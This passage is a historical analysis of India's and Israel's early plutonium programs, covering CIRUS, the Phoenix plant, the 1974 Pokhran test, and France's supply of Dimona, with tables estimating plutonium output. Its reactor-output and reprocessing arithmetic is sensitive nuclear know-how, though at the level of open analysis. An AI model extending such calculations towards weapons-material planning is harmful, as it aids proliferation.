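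Hughes suspected the motive was largely nationalism. India disliked foreign controls, and the plant brought prestige at a low cost. But a country that wanted nuclear weapons would have had to build the same plant.

Hughes found no sign of weapons research. India planned to spend around $300 million on military research and development over five years, but his analysts could not identify a weapons laboratory or any scientists doing the relevant work. They expected such scientists to reveal themselves through their publications or their questions to Western colleagues at conferences. Hughes concluded that India had probably not decided to make weapons. But it had taken a first deliberate step by gaining access to unsafeguarded plutonium, and he thought it "probably no accident" that all its actions so far were compatible with a weapons program.

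This was a good assessment, but its weak point was that scientists who work in secret don't publish. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Bhabha had set up a study group in January 1962 on how matter behaves at very high pressures, which is important for weapon design. Its members sent their papers only to him. The group was not a weapons program, however, and India did not set up a team to design an explosive until April 1965.

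Hughes's doubts about civilian need have also held up well. India's first breeder, a small test reactor, started only in 1985, twenty-one years after the plant. Bhabha did have a long-term plan to use plutonium in breeders, though, and a country might reasonably want to learn reprocessing early. After Jawaharlal Nehru's death, R.K. Nehru, a diplomat from the prime minister's family, told Plimsoll that the plant's main significance was its availability for military manufacture, and that the prime minister had known this when he authorised it. The remark is second-hand, and he made it while Indians were arguing over whether to build a bomb, but it agrees with what Hughes had concluded from the economics.

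### A plant that seldom ran well

Phoenix had an explosion within months of opening and ran at a fraction of its capacity. The first small piece of plutonium metal came in August 1965. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the plant then produced so little that India did not have enough plutonium for one device until about 1969.

An Indian journalist critical of the nuclear industry, Bidwai (1983), in *Reprocessing Spent N-Fuel*, blamed haste. He wrote that the department had commissioned the plant without clearance from its own safety committee, and that it was badly contaminated within months, so that workers had to clean it by hand. He added that Indian reprocessing plants in general lost more than 20 per cent of their fissile material. (Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini allow for losses of only 2 to 4 per cent in their estimate of India's stock.)

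The Department of Atomic Energy concedes "significant difficulties" in the early days but says that nobody's health suffered. Its account of safety oversight is fairly close to what Bidwai alleged. It recalls that India had no nuclear regulator then and that A.K. Ganguly, the head of safety, would discuss a problem and give clearance on the spot.

The Trombay reprocessing plant closed in 1974 for a complete rebuild and reopened in 1983 or 1984. In its 2025 newsletter *Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, BARC celebrates more than six decades of reprocessing there, a count that includes the roughly nine years when the plant was shut.

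### How much plutonium India had

The stock at any date depends on how much plutonium CIRUS had put into its fuel and how much of that the plant had got out again. The first part is a matter of arithmetic. At full power all year, with Rajaraman's 0.9 grams per MWd, the reactor would make 40 × 365 × 0.9 grams, or 13.1 kilograms. (The figure per MWd is a little lower than the one for Dimona because it applies to fuel that stays in the reactor longer.)

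A reactor's capacity factor is the share of its maximum output that it actually achieves, and experts disagree about the figure for CIRUS. Rajaraman assumes 70 per cent for the period up to 1991, which gives 9.2 kilograms of plutonium a year. Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini put the lifetime average between 30 and 50 per cent, and they report that specialists from American national laboratories settled on about 40 per cent for CIRUS and Dhruva together. At 40 per cent, CIRUS would have made 5.3 kilograms a year.

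The lower figure is easier to believe. Indian officials usually publish a reactor's availability, the share of time it was able to run, and this can be high even when output is low. In 2008, for example, the director at Trombay reported 90 per cent availability for CIRUS, but the reactor was generally running at 20 MW, half its full power, so its capacity factor was about 45 per cent. Nobody has published the equivalent numbers for the 1960s, when the operators were less experienced.

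Two figures indicate how much plutonium India had separated. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, India had enough for one device, or about 6 kilograms, around 1969. About 19 kilograms later went into Purnima, a small research reactor that ran at Trombay in the early 1970s. The physicist P.K. Iyengar started work on it after visiting the Soviet nuclear laboratories at Dubna in 1968–69. Purnima used plutonium fuel and did not slow its neutrons, so it gave Indian physicists experience useful for breeder reactors and for explosives.

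The 1974 device used 5 to 7 kilograms of plutonium. If none of it came from Purnima, India must have separated about 25 kilograms by the day of the test. India recovered the plutonium used in Purnima. Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini assume that none of this plutonium went into weapons, but if some of it went into the device, a total of 19 kilograms would have been enough.

The table counts CIRUS's production from the start of 1964, soon after the reactor reached full power. The last column is a straight-line interpolation between the known points: zero in August 1964, 6 kilograms at the end of 1969 and 25 kilograms in May 1974. The real amounts certainly changed less evenly.

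| End of | In CIRUS fuel, at 40 per cent | In CIRUS fuel, at 70 per cent | Separated (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 5 kg | 9 kg | under 1 kg |
| 1965 | 11 kg | 18 kg | 2 kg |
| 1966 | 16 kg | 28 kg | 3 kg |
| 1967 | 21 kg | 37 kg | 4 kg |
| 1968 | 26 kg | 46 kg | 5 kg |
| 1969 | 32 kg | 55 kg | 6 kg |
| 1970 | 37 kg | 64 kg | 10 kg |
| 1971 | 42 kg | 74 kg | 15 kg |
| 1972 | 47 kg | 83 kg | 19 kg |
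| 1973 | 53 kg | 92 kg | 23 kg |
| May 1974 | 55 kg | 95 kg | 25 kg |

On these numbers, the reactor had made enough plutonium for five devices by the end of 1969, even at the lower capacity factor, and the plant had recovered enough for one. To obtain 6 kilograms from fuel at 500 MWd per tonne, the plant had to treat about 13 tonnes, plus enough to make up for losses. At its nominal rate, it could have treated 150 tonnes in five years, so it ran at around a tenth of its capacity in that period and perhaps a third in the next period. This poor performance is consistent with Bidwai's account of the plant.

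### Twenty to thirty weapons

American analysts thought India's plutonium stock was much larger. According to the National Security Archive's summary of a January 1972 note, the State Department's intelligence bureau judged that India could produce about 20 to 30 weapons. At 6 kilograms each, these would have needed 120 to 180 kilograms of plutonium.

A few weeks later, in a second paper, *Possibility of an Indian Nuclear Test*, the same bureau's director, Ray Cline (1972), estimated that CIRUS might have made as much as 70 kilograms of plutonium, of which the reprocessing plant could already have extracted 50 to 60. That is enough for eight to ten weapons, well short of the earlier figure of 20 or 30. To build that many, India would have had to use only 2 or 3 kilograms in each, at most about half of what a first-generation bomb needs.

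The January figure therefore can't have been the number of bombs India could have made from the plutonium it held. The analysts may have been looking ahead to power reactors. Cline thought that each of India's new Canadian-type reactors could make 160 kilograms of clean plutonium a year, enough for 26 weapons at 6 kilograms each. On the day of the 1974 test, the bureau forecast that two such reactors then under construction, both without safeguards, could eventually provide for 50 to 70 weapons. That is close to the two reactors' combined output for a single year by Cline's estimate, which is consistent with the January figure being a forecast but doesn't prove it.

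Most of the remaining gap between Cline's 50 to 60 kilograms and the 15 or so in the table comes from two assumptions. The first is that CIRUS ran at about two-thirds of capacity for eight years, which it had to do to make 70 kilograms by early 1972. At 40 per cent it would have made 42. The second is that the plant kept up with the reactor. Cline wrote in the body of the paper only that it "could" have done so, but the opening summary states that India "probably" had 50 to 60 kilograms available.

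If the plant had separated only 6 kilograms of plutonium by 1969, it could hardly have reached 50 by February 1972, because it would have had to recover about 14 kilograms a year. The plant had a backlog of old fuel to draw on, but at a burnup of 500 MWd per tonne it would have had to treat more than 30 tonnes a year. That was above its nominal capacity, and it had never operated close to that capacity.

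The American analysts had little data beyond rated capacities, because India had stopped sharing its plutonium statistics with Canada in about 1970. The 1969 date rests on a single history rather than plant records, but it is consistent with the plant's reputation and with something Bhabha did in 1965.

### Bhabha's eighteen months

Bhabha was always confident that India could build a bomb soon. He told Nehru in 1960 that it would take about a year. In February 1961 he said "about two years I suppose", and on 4 October 1964, less than two weeks before China's first test, he said eighteen months from the decision to build one. In February 1965 he gave the same estimate to George Ball, the American undersecretary of state, and said that with an American blueprint India could do it in six months.

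Two months later Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, noted that Bhabha had also asked whether the United States would supply "a moderate amount of plutonium" for research and development. The Nuclear Weapon Archive records both conversations. The second makes the first hard to take at face value, because India would not have needed to ask for plutonium if Phoenix had been producing properly.

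Bhabha's eighteen-month timeline, counted from October 1964, would have ended in April 1966. By then India had separated perhaps 2 kilograms of plutonium. Even with an immediate order and a finished design, he would have missed that date by about three years for lack of plutonium. The official American estimate that October, one to three years, was wrong for the same reason.

Bhabha was also campaigning when he argued in a radio speech on 24 October 1964 that 50 atomic bombs would cost under $21 million. He took his prices from the American program for peaceful explosions, where they covered one more device from an industry that had already built tens of thousands. China had spent more than $4 billion by then. Bhabha must have known the difference, and his eagerness probably affected his timetable too.

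His estimate was plausible for the last stage of the work, though. When Indira Gandhi gave her approval in September 1972, the plutonium had been separated and much of the design was done, and the test followed twenty months later.

### A limited approval, a halt and a restart

No Indian prime minister approved work on an explosive until late 1964. India lost a border war with China in the autumn of 1962, and in December the Jana Sangh, an opposition party, made the first formal demand in parliament for nuclear weapons. Bhabha asked Nehru for permission to hold a test in Ladakh, near the Chinese border, although India had no separated plutonium at the time.

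Nehru died in May 1964. His successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed the bomb, and the Chinese test of 16 October did not immediately change his mind. But his party was divided, and Bhabha was the only scientist with the standing to speak on the subject. On 27 November, after parliament had voted down a Jana Sangh motion to make nuclear weapons, Shastri announced that he and Bhabha agreed on developing nuclear explosives for peaceful engineering. The announcement gave Bhabha most of what he wanted and deprived the bomb lobby of its best advocate.

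Shastri gave formal approval in April 1965, and Bhabha put the physicist Raja Ramanna in charge of a small design group, the Study of Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes. Homi Sethna, who later ran the Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that in September 1965, during the war with Pakistan, Shastri told Bhabha to go ahead with development but not to test without cabinet clearance. Little of this was written down, and the project existed almost entirely as an understanding between the two men. Both died in January 1966, less than two weeks apart, Shastri of a heart attack and Bhabha in an air crash.

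Indira Gandhi, the new prime minister, chose Vikram Sarabhai to succeed Bhabha. Sarabhai was a pacifist, and he thought nuclear weapons useless without a very expensive defence system around them. In June 1966 he ordered Ramanna's group to stop and had its papers confiscated, possibly without consulting Gandhi. The scientists resumed work in late 1967. It isn't clear whether the government had changed its policy by then or the scientists had worn down Sarabhai's resistance.

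The halt in design work lasted around eighteen months but probably delayed the test by much less. India had only 3 or 4 kilograms of separated plutonium at the time, so even a finished design would have had to wait for enough plutonium to make a core. Work on the reactor and the plant continued throughout.

After 1969, plutonium was no longer the main obstacle. India had enough for one device, but it had no finished device to put it in and no instruction from the prime minister to build one. The first 6 kilograms were ready about five years before the test. The Purnima research reactor is further evidence, because scientists who were short of material for a bomb would be unlikely to have tied up 19 kilograms of plutonium in it.

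It is less clear what held the project back between 1969 and 1972. About 75 scientists were working in small teams on different parts of the device. Some of those parts were difficult, and the teams also lacked firm political backing. The historian George Perkovich, whom the National Security Archive quotes, conjectures that support in principle came in late 1971, when India won another war with Pakistan. In his sequence, concentrated work on the components began in the spring of 1972, and Gandhi approved final preparations that September. If he is right, the main building work began within months of the political shift, which suggests that politics had held the project back more than technical difficulty had.

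### Approval and test

Gandhi gave her approval in September 1972, but American officials missed the decision. A study for the National Security Council (1972), dated 1 September, found "no firm intelligence" that she had given a go-ahead and put the chances of a test over the next several years at about even. Cline had made the opposite mistake in February, when he thought India might well have built one or more devices already.

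The Americans were right only about where the plutonium would come from. Briefing papers in *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (Sisco, 1972), an October file by an assistant secretary of state, named CIRUS as the most likely source among the reactors that had received American help, because inspectors watched the others. As far as American officials knew, no foreign country had supplied India with plutonium.

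In the twenty months between Gandhi's approval and the test, American intelligence agencies wrote less about the Indian program than before. In the spring of 1973, Ramanna would not let John Pinajian, an American scientist posted to India, into the Trombay laboratory for an experiment that the Indian authorities had already approved. Pinajian concluded that India might well have decided on a test. The consulate in Bombay passed on his conclusion, describing it as subjective, and the report had little effect. In January 1974 the American embassy thought an early test less likely than in previous years because the Indian economy was in trouble.

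Gandhi said publicly in May 1973 that her government was studying peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, including their ecological and geological aspects. Schneider reviewed such statements on the day of the test and found "no dissimulation". That was generous, because the statements were true but incomplete. Gandhi had approved the preparations for the test eight months before her May 1973 remarks.

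India exploded the device on 18 May 1974 in an underground shaft at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. It contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Indian officials first gave the yield as 12 kilotons, while outside analysts put it at 4 to 6, and Iyengar later said 8 to 10. Gandhi had kept the test so secret that her foreign minister had only 48 hours' notice. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, but Ramanna, who had led the work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

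Reprocessing accounts for the largest share of the nearly fourteen years between CIRUS's first chain reaction and the test. The reactor's bad start from 1960 to 1963 probably caused little delay, because the reprocessing plant was not ready to take its fuel before August 1964. The table assigns each period to whatever most limited progress at the time. The boundary at 1969 is approximate, and one could reasonably assign more of the following three years to design.

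| Period | Length | Main constraint | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1960 to October 1963 | 3¼ years | Reactor and reprocessing | CIRUS ran erratically, partly because of impure fuel, while Phoenix was still unfinished |
| October 1963 to August 1964 | 10 months | Reprocessing | CIRUS reached full power and its used fuel waited for the plant |
| August 1964 to about 1969 | About 5 years | Reprocessing | Faults kept the plant's output to about 6 kg; Sarabhai also stopped design work from June 1966 to late 1967 |
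| About 1969 to spring 1972 | About 3 years | Politics, then design | India had plutonium for one device but no order to build it |
| Spring 1972 to May 1974 | 2 years | Design and preparation | Scientists built the components, Gandhi approved final preparations in September 1972, and India held the test |

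## France's supply of the Dimona reactor

Israel's reactor at Dimona was about as powerful as CIRUS and also ran on natural uranium and heavy water, but Israel had a clearer purpose in buying it than India had with CIRUS. In 1955, soon after David Ben-Gurion returned as prime minister, he ordered a secret study of how Israel could gain the option of making nuclear explosives. He gave the job to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defence ministry, according to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), a collection of declassified documents with a commentary.

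Peres and Ernst David Bergmann, the chemist who chaired Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, disagreed about the method. Bergmann wanted Israelis to do most of the work themselves. Peres thought a small country had no time to repeat what others had already done and looked for a single foreign supplier that would sell as complete a package as possible.

Bergmann first asked the United States, in July 1956, for help with a 10 MW natural-uranium reactor and for 10 tons of heavy water. The American commission replied in September that it could agree only under a new treaty with stricter safeguards, because such a reactor could make plutonium. Israel dropped the request. John Hall had feared that an American withdrawal would send buyers to less careful suppliers. In this case, American conditions were enough to send Israel to France, because the two countries were already talking.

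Israel accepted a small American research reactor at Nahal Soreq, which later helped hide the large one at Dimona. In April 1958 Bergmann told an American diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor, and US intelligence assumed he meant Soreq.

### Earlier work with the French

French and Israeli scientists had known each other since 1949, when the physicist Francis Perrin, a friend of Bergmann's, visited the Weizmann Institute near Tel Aviv. Israelis then went to work at Saclay, the French research centre outside Paris. The two countries shared research on making heavy water and on extracting uranium from phosphate rock. In 1954 they signed an agreement under which Israel received unpublished French reports and sent students to French nuclear centres.

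Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Israel's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1997) describes France and Israel as nearly equal partners, with Israelis helping to build the first French production reactor, G-1, and the separation plant beside it at Marcoule. But André Finkelstein, who worked on international affairs at the French Atomic Energy Commission in those years, said in *Interview with André Finkelstein by Avner Cohen* (Cohen, 1993) that Israel was a small country with a few top scientists and that France had not expected any technical help from it.

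Even if Finkelstein is right, the Israelis learned a good deal. When American inspectors visited Dimona in January 1964, they met a reactor theorist who had worked in France for two years and calculated the effects of control rods in a reactor with a different layout. Five of the operators had trained on a Swiss reactor and run it without Swiss help. The head of mechanical engineering had spent a year at the Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology in Tennessee while Dimona was still a secret from the American government. Bhabha had also sent people to Chalk River before CIRUS started. In both countries, trained staff stayed on after the foreign engineers went home.

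### From a small reactor to a large one

In September 1956 the French and Israeli atomic energy commissions agreed in principle that France would sell Israel a small research reactor. Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal that summer, and France wanted Israel to join an attack on Egypt. French, British and Israeli leaders planned the attack at Sèvres, near Paris, from 22 to 24 October, and at the end of the meeting the politicians also approved the reactor sale. The deal did not yet include a plant to separate plutonium.

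The attack began on 29 October and collapsed within days under American and Soviet pressure. The Soviet premier threatened London, Paris and Tel Aviv with rockets. On 7 November Peres and Golda Meir, the Israeli foreign minister, met the French foreign minister, Christian Pineau, and the defence minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, and may have obtained a promise of help with a nuclear deterrent. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, reportedly said that France "owed" Israel (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Israeli Nuclear Program*, 2018).

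Both governments had already approved the sale before Suez, but the crisis helps to explain the reactor's size. Over the following year, the planned reactor grew from a small one into a plutonium producer on roughly the scale of G-1, and the deal came to include separation technology. Cohen and Burr add that France was moving towards its own bomb at the time, which let Peres be more open about what he wanted. Finkelstein saw no strong connection between the French and Israeli programs. He thought Mollet probably felt indebted, but that French sympathy for Israel predated Suez.

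The negotiations took another year, which Finkelstein attributed to the "messy French administration". By late September 1957, when the French government was about to fall, Peres needed only the signatures of Pineau, still foreign minister, and Bourgès-Maunoury, who had become prime minister.

In *A back-dated deal with a toppled French PM*, Ginsburg tells the story from a biography of Peres. On Monday 30 September, Pineau told Peres he could not help, because the Americans might impose sanctions that would cripple France's own nuclear program if they found out, and the Soviet Union might respond by giving Egypt nuclear weapons. Peres said the reactor was for peaceful purposes and that Israel would consult France before changing its use. Pineau gave way and dictated the terms to his secretary, and he and Peres signed them. Peres then took the paper to the prime minister's office and waited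 there until nearly midnight, while Bourgès-Maunoury was in parliament losing a vote over Algeria.

Peres obtained Bourgès-Maunoury's spoken consent late that night. At nine the next morning Bourgès-Maunoury, who was no longer prime minister, signed a letter of approval dated the previous day. Peres later asked his biographer, "Of what significance is that between friends?" The details come largely from Peres, who liked telling the story, but the same outline appears in the historian Avner Cohen's interview with Finkelstein. The main agreement followed in October. Cohen and Burr date it to the 3rd in one passage and the 30th in another, and the earlier date fits better with Peres's hurry.

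### What France gained, and what it asked for

Israel paid a commercial price for its reactor, whereas India had received CIRUS largely as aid. Mollet insisted on a very high price, and Finkelstein recalled that Israel also had to buy two dilapidated French ships as part of the payment. The American inspectors of 1964 put the cost of the whole Dimona centre at about $60 million, including an overrun of about 30 per cent on the reactor. That is three and a half times the cost of CIRUS, but it also covers laboratories and a uranium plant, and it excludes whatever the inspectors did not see.

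France also had political reasons. It was fighting a war in Algeria, and Israel was a friendly country in a hostile region with useful intelligence on North Africa. A French general on the commission's board argued that half of American physicists were Jewish, so Israel must have America's atomic secrets and would share them. Finkelstein thought this argument was stupid. He blamed French exports in general on officials who never considered the politics. He called France "the most irresponsible country on nonproliferation", though he thought Canada had also been irresponsible to sell India a heavy-water reactor.

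Besides the peaceful-use pledge, France had a claim on the reactor's used fuel. In December 1960 the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told his American counterpart that France would supply the raw materials and receive any plutonium the reactor made. The Israelis told the 1964 inspectors that they had to return the first load of fuel to "our friends", who also required a record of each fuel unit.

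This safeguard was unlikely to last, because in 1964 the Israelis expected to make all their own fuel from the third load onwards, and possibly from the second. As at CIRUS, the supplier's claim weakened once the buyer could make its own fuel elements.

### The reactor, its heavy water and its fuel

French engineers called the Israeli reactor EL-102. It resembled EL-3, a research reactor that started at Saclay in 1957, but EL-3 used slightly enriched fuel and was designed for testing materials. EL-102 was larger, used natural uranium and suited plutonium production. Couve de Murville called it a replica of the Marcoule plant. He was wrong about the type, since the Marcoule reactors used graphite, but his description of the purpose was fair.

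The main contractor was SACM, an Alsatian engineering company that had worked on Marcoule. It dealt with Israel through a front company with its own letterhead and a false address. As many as 2,500 French people allegedly lived at Dimona by the end of the 1950s, and had to send their letters home through a post-office box in Latin America. For the Indian reactor at Trombay, Canada had sent advisers, but India supplied the labour.

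Work on the site began in 1958. In May 1961, two American scientists became the first foreign inspectors to see it. Staebler and Croach (1961) reported in *Visit to Israel by U.M. Staebler and J.W. Croach, Jr* that the outer structure of the reactor building was barely complete. The core vessel had welding problems and was not expected at Dimona for about another year.

Like CIRUS, the reactor needed about 20 tons of heavy water. Norsk Hydro in Norway was the only company outside the United States that could supply it, and when Bergmann first asked, the Norwegians said they had none to spare before the end of 1960. His friend Gunnar Randers, who ran Norway's atomic energy institute, found a quicker way. Noratom, a new Norwegian company, had earlier sold heavy water to Britain, which no longer needed it. Noratom took the surplus back on paper and sold it to Israel, and the British shipped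 it there directly. This also meant that Noratom did not have to apply for a Norwegian export licence.

Bergmann had hoped to avoid safeguards, and Randers was willing to be flexible, but the Norwegian foreign ministry was not. In the agreement of 25 February 1959, Israel promised peaceful use and accepted inspections, which gave Norway a stronger formal right to inspect than Canada had at CIRUS. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Norway had the right to inspect the heavy water for 32 years but did so only once, in April 1961, before any of it was in the reactor.

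France supplied the first core, which held 166 fuel elements of 50 kilograms each, or 8.3 tonnes of uranium. Israel was also building plants to make its own fuel, and their size puzzled the American visitors. The U.S. Inspection Team (1964) calculated that within two years Israel would be able to make 50 to 60 tonnes of uranium metal a year, five or six times what the reactor needed on its stated schedule. The Israelis explained that they had bought the smallest furnace on the market and had matched the plant to the amount of uranium they expected to extract from their phosphates.

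Under the stated schedule, each load would stay in the reactor for a year or more, until it reached a burnup of at least 1,000 MWd per tonne. The large fuel plant makes much more sense if Israel was planning for the 27 tonnes of fuel a year that weapon-grade production would need.

### 26 megawatts or 40

In December 1960 Ben-Gurion announced a 24 MW reactor. Manes Pratt, the director of Dimona, told Staebler and Croach five months later that it was 26 MW, and the IAEA's database still listed 26 MW in 2021. Most outside analysts think the reactor ran at about 40 MW from the beginning.

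The main reason is the cooling system. The reactor had three separate loops to carry heat away from the core, each with a capacity of 13 MW. Staebler and Croach listed one of them as a spare, which left two loops to remove the declared 26 MW. The rest of the 1961 data matches that figure. Two pumps moved 1,800 cubic metres of heavy water an hour, which warmed by 11 degrees as it passed through the core and carried off about 26 MW. Running the third pump as well would bring the total to nearly 39 MW.

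When the Americans raised this in 1964, the Israelis said they might increase the power by 15 to 20 per cent on two loops but could not run all three together, because the pressure would lift the fuel elements out of place. One of the Americans suggested that a design change could fix that, and the Israelis replied only that the flow was already pretty high. The U.S. Inspection Team thought the statement might be true, but that fairly simple changes to the core and fuel would allow the full 39 MW.

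The cooling towers partly support the Israeli account. The two towers were each designed for 15 MW, so together they could remove 30 MW in the conditions their designers had assumed, which matches 26 MW plus 15 or 20 per cent. However, the Israelis had designed them conservatively, and towers can usually exceed their rating in cool weather.

A spare loop could be a sensible precaution in a 26 MW reactor or a way to disguise a 39 MW one, so the equipment doesn't show which was intended. Private statements are better evidence. In August 1957, before Israel and France had signed, Randers wrote to his colleague, the director of Noratom, that Israel needed heavy water for a 40 MW "production reactor". This was three years before Israel needed a cover story. When Cohen suggested it to him, Finkelstein also agreed that Israel had asked for a reactor whose power it could raise, and that the French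 had understood why.

The difference does not matter much for a first bomb, because even the reactor that Israel admitted to could have made enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. By the formula given earlier, a reactor running at full power and low burnup for 270 days a year would produce 6.9 kilograms of plutonium annually at 26 MW, 7.9 at 30 MW and 10.3 at 39 MW.

### When the reactor started

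Published dates for Dimona's first chain reaction range from 1962 to 1964, but the best evidence points to late December 1963. The American inspectors learned on 17 January 1964 that the reactor was already working, and the next day Pratt told them it had started on 26 December. The inspectors' report gives 26 December as a Sunday, but it was a Thursday, so the exact day may be wrong. *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor*, by Glaser and Miller, also gives December 1963.

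The Nuclear Weapon Archive's date of 1962 is hard to reconcile with the state of the site in 1961. The core vessel was not due until about mid-1962, and the builders still had to install it, connect the cooling system and test everything. In 1961, Pratt's staff told Staebler and Croach that they expected to finish in 1964.

Dates in 1964 probably refer to operation at useful power. A reactor can sustain a chain reaction while producing almost no heat, and therefore almost no plutonium. Pratt planned a long series of tests, a gradual rise towards full power starting in October or November 1964, and a formal opening in January 1965. If he kept to this plan, the reactor made very little plutonium in its first year.

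American inspectors saw little sign of rapid production after that either. In April 1966 the US Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that there was only a "bare possibility" that the reactor had recently made about 3 kilograms of plutonium. Its inspectors saw only what Israel showed them, so this is weak evidence of how much the reactor had made.

### Vanunu's figures

Nearly everything known about the later years comes from Mordechai Vanunu, who worked at Dimona as a technician from November 1976 to October 1985, part of that time in the separation plant. In September 1985 he secretly took about sixty photographs, and the following January he left Israel with the photographs and his notes. The *Sunday Times* in London published his account on 5 October 1986. By then Israeli agents had kidnapped him and taken him back to Israel, where a court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18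 years in prison.

Analysts broadly accept that Vanunu's information was genuine, but his numbers lead to different estimates of how much plutonium the reactor made. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin tried to resolve this in 2021 by checking his figures against a computer model of the reactor. They took the core's dimensions from the American notes of 1961 and simulated how neutrons would change the fuel over time. It isn't clear whether the American visitors measured anything or only wrote down what they heard, but the model core holds about 8.5 tonnes of uranium, close to the 8.3 tonnes that the 1964 inspectors recorded after examining the fuel.

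Vanunu had noted the plutonium content of the liquid at one stage of the separation plant, about 0.175 grams per litre, and a standard flow of 20.9 litres an hour. The plant ran day and night for 242 days a year and closed for maintenance in the summer. The year's output was therefore:

*0.175 × 20.9 × 24 × 242 = 21,243 grams*

Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin round this down to 20 kilograms to allow for interruptions. That is twice what the original reactor could make. Vanunu's figures also imply 0.39 grams of plutonium per kilogram of uranium, so the plant must have treated about 51 tonnes of fuel a year. He said each load stayed in the reactor for three months, which means three loads a year of about 17 tonnes each, twice what the original core held.

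Vanunu's description of the fuel rods explains the difference. He remembered them as two inches (5 centimetres) thick, while the rods in the 1961 notes were 3.56 centimetres. The thicker rods would hold almost exactly twice as much uranium in the same vessel. Vanunu reported the thickness of the rods and the flow in the plant separately, so it would be an odd coincidence if the two figures agreed this well and were both wrong. The 51 tonnes a year is also close to the 50 to 60 tonnes that the American inspectors had thought excessive in 1964.

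### Three phases of production

From this Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin reconstruct the reactor's history in three phases, and then extend the last one to 2020.

| Period | Power | Fuel | Plutonium a year | Total for the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1970 | 39 MW | Natural uranium | 10 kg | 70 kg |
| 1971–1976 | 71 MW | Uranium enriched to 0.95 per cent | 20 kg | 120 kg |
| 1977–1986 | 86 MW | Uranium enriched to 1.5 per cent | 20 kg | 200 kg |
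| 1987–2020, if nothing changed | 86 MW | Uranium enriched to 1.5 per cent | 20 kg | 680 kg |

The first phase counts 1964 as a full year of production, which by Pratt's schedule overstates plutonium output by about 10 kilograms. This hardly changes the total for 2020 but greatly affects the estimated date of the first bomb.

Unnamed American officials thought the reactor's power rose to about 70 MW, the level used for the second phase, in the early 1970s. The operators could have run the reactor at higher power without adding uranium, but only by changing the fuel more often or accepting a higher burnup, and Vanunu's figures rule out both. The model therefore uses the thicker rods, although in the simulation these needed slightly enriched uranium instead of natural uranium.

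In the third phase Israel was also making tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons. Making tritium uses up neutrons, so the reactor needed more enriched fuel, which yields less plutonium per megawatt-day. The reactor had to run at 86 MW to keep making 20 kilograms of plutonium a year.

The supply of enriched fuel is the weakest part of this history. Vanunu said that Israel began enriching uranium at Dimona between 1979 and 1981, several years after the model first requires enriched fuel. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin mention one other possible source, the weapon-grade uranium that Israel allegedly obtained in the 1960s from a nuclear fuel company in Pennsylvania. If Israel had received 300 kilograms of this uranium and diluted all of it, the result would have been 115 tonnes of fuel, but the second phase needed about 300 tonnes. Either Israel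 had another source, or the change to thicker rods came later than 1971.

### Why not 40 kilograms a year

The *Sunday Times* reported that Dimona made 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. This number also came from Vanunu, who said the plant cast nine 130-gram "buttons" of plutonium a week. Over 34.6 working weeks, that comes to 40.5 kilograms.

Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think the figure is probably wrong. Israel was modernising its weapons at the time, so some of the buttons may have contained plutonium from earlier bombs, and Vanunu would not have known this. To make 40 kilograms of new plutonium a year in the third phase, the reactor would have had to run at about 170 MW, more than four times its original power, with still more uranium in the core. They consider this impractical in a reactor of that design.

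The physical argument is stronger than their reading of the testimony. Vanunu also said that the liquid often flowed through the plant at well above the standard rate, up to 35 litres an hour, which would mean about 36 kilograms a year. In their earlier paper, this led Glaser and Miller to consider a reactor power of 140 MW. They also considered whether the plant was working through a backlog of old fuel, but doubted that one could last for the eight years Vanunu was there. Recycled plutonium would explain the extra buttons, but it doesn't obviously explain the faster flow at a stage that handles newly dissolved fuel.

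### The total, and the doubts about cooling

The figures in the table add up to 1,070 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 2020. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin treat that as a maximum, because it is far more than Israel seems to need. They suppose that Israel had enough plutonium sometime after 1986 and then kept the reactor running mainly for tritium, which has a half-life of 12.3 years and so needs constant replacement. The total falls to 830 kilograms if plutonium production halved in 1997, or to 730 if it halved in 1987.

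The published estimate is 830 kilograms of plutonium, plus or minus 100. The paper acknowledges that the halving is arbitrary and that it can't assign real error bars, so the range is closer to a judgement than a measurement. The range also excludes the paper's own maximum. At 5 kilograms each, 830 kilograms would be enough for about 166 warheads.

The larger uncertainty is whether the reactor ever ran at 71 or 86 MW. Its cooling towers could originally remove only 30 MW of heat, and they look the same in satellite pictures from 1971 and 2021. Israel could have replaced the equipment inside them or added another cooling system that is not visible from above. The thicker fuel rods would also have obstructed the flow of heavy water and required stronger pumps. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin modelled only the behaviour of neutrons and assumed that the cooling was sufficient.

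If the reactor stayed at about 40 MW, it would have made about 570 kilograms of plutonium by 2020. Glaser and Miller called this case highly unlikely, mainly because it contradicts Vanunu's account. The size of the Israeli arsenal doesn't help to decide whether the reactor's power was raised further, since 570 kilograms would still be enough for more than 100 warheads, and outside estimates of the stockpile are lower than that. There is much less doubt about the first phase, on which Israel's first weapons depended, because it needs only the three loops that Pratt described and cooling towers that could somewhat exceed their rating.

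### New construction at the site

Dimona has operated longer than any other plutonium production reactor, and Israel now seems to be preparing for its shutdown. Satellite images published in February 2021 showed a deep excavation near the reactor. The Arms Control Association cites an estimate that digging began in 2018 or 2019. In September 2025 the Associated Press published new images of a large building under construction on the same spot.

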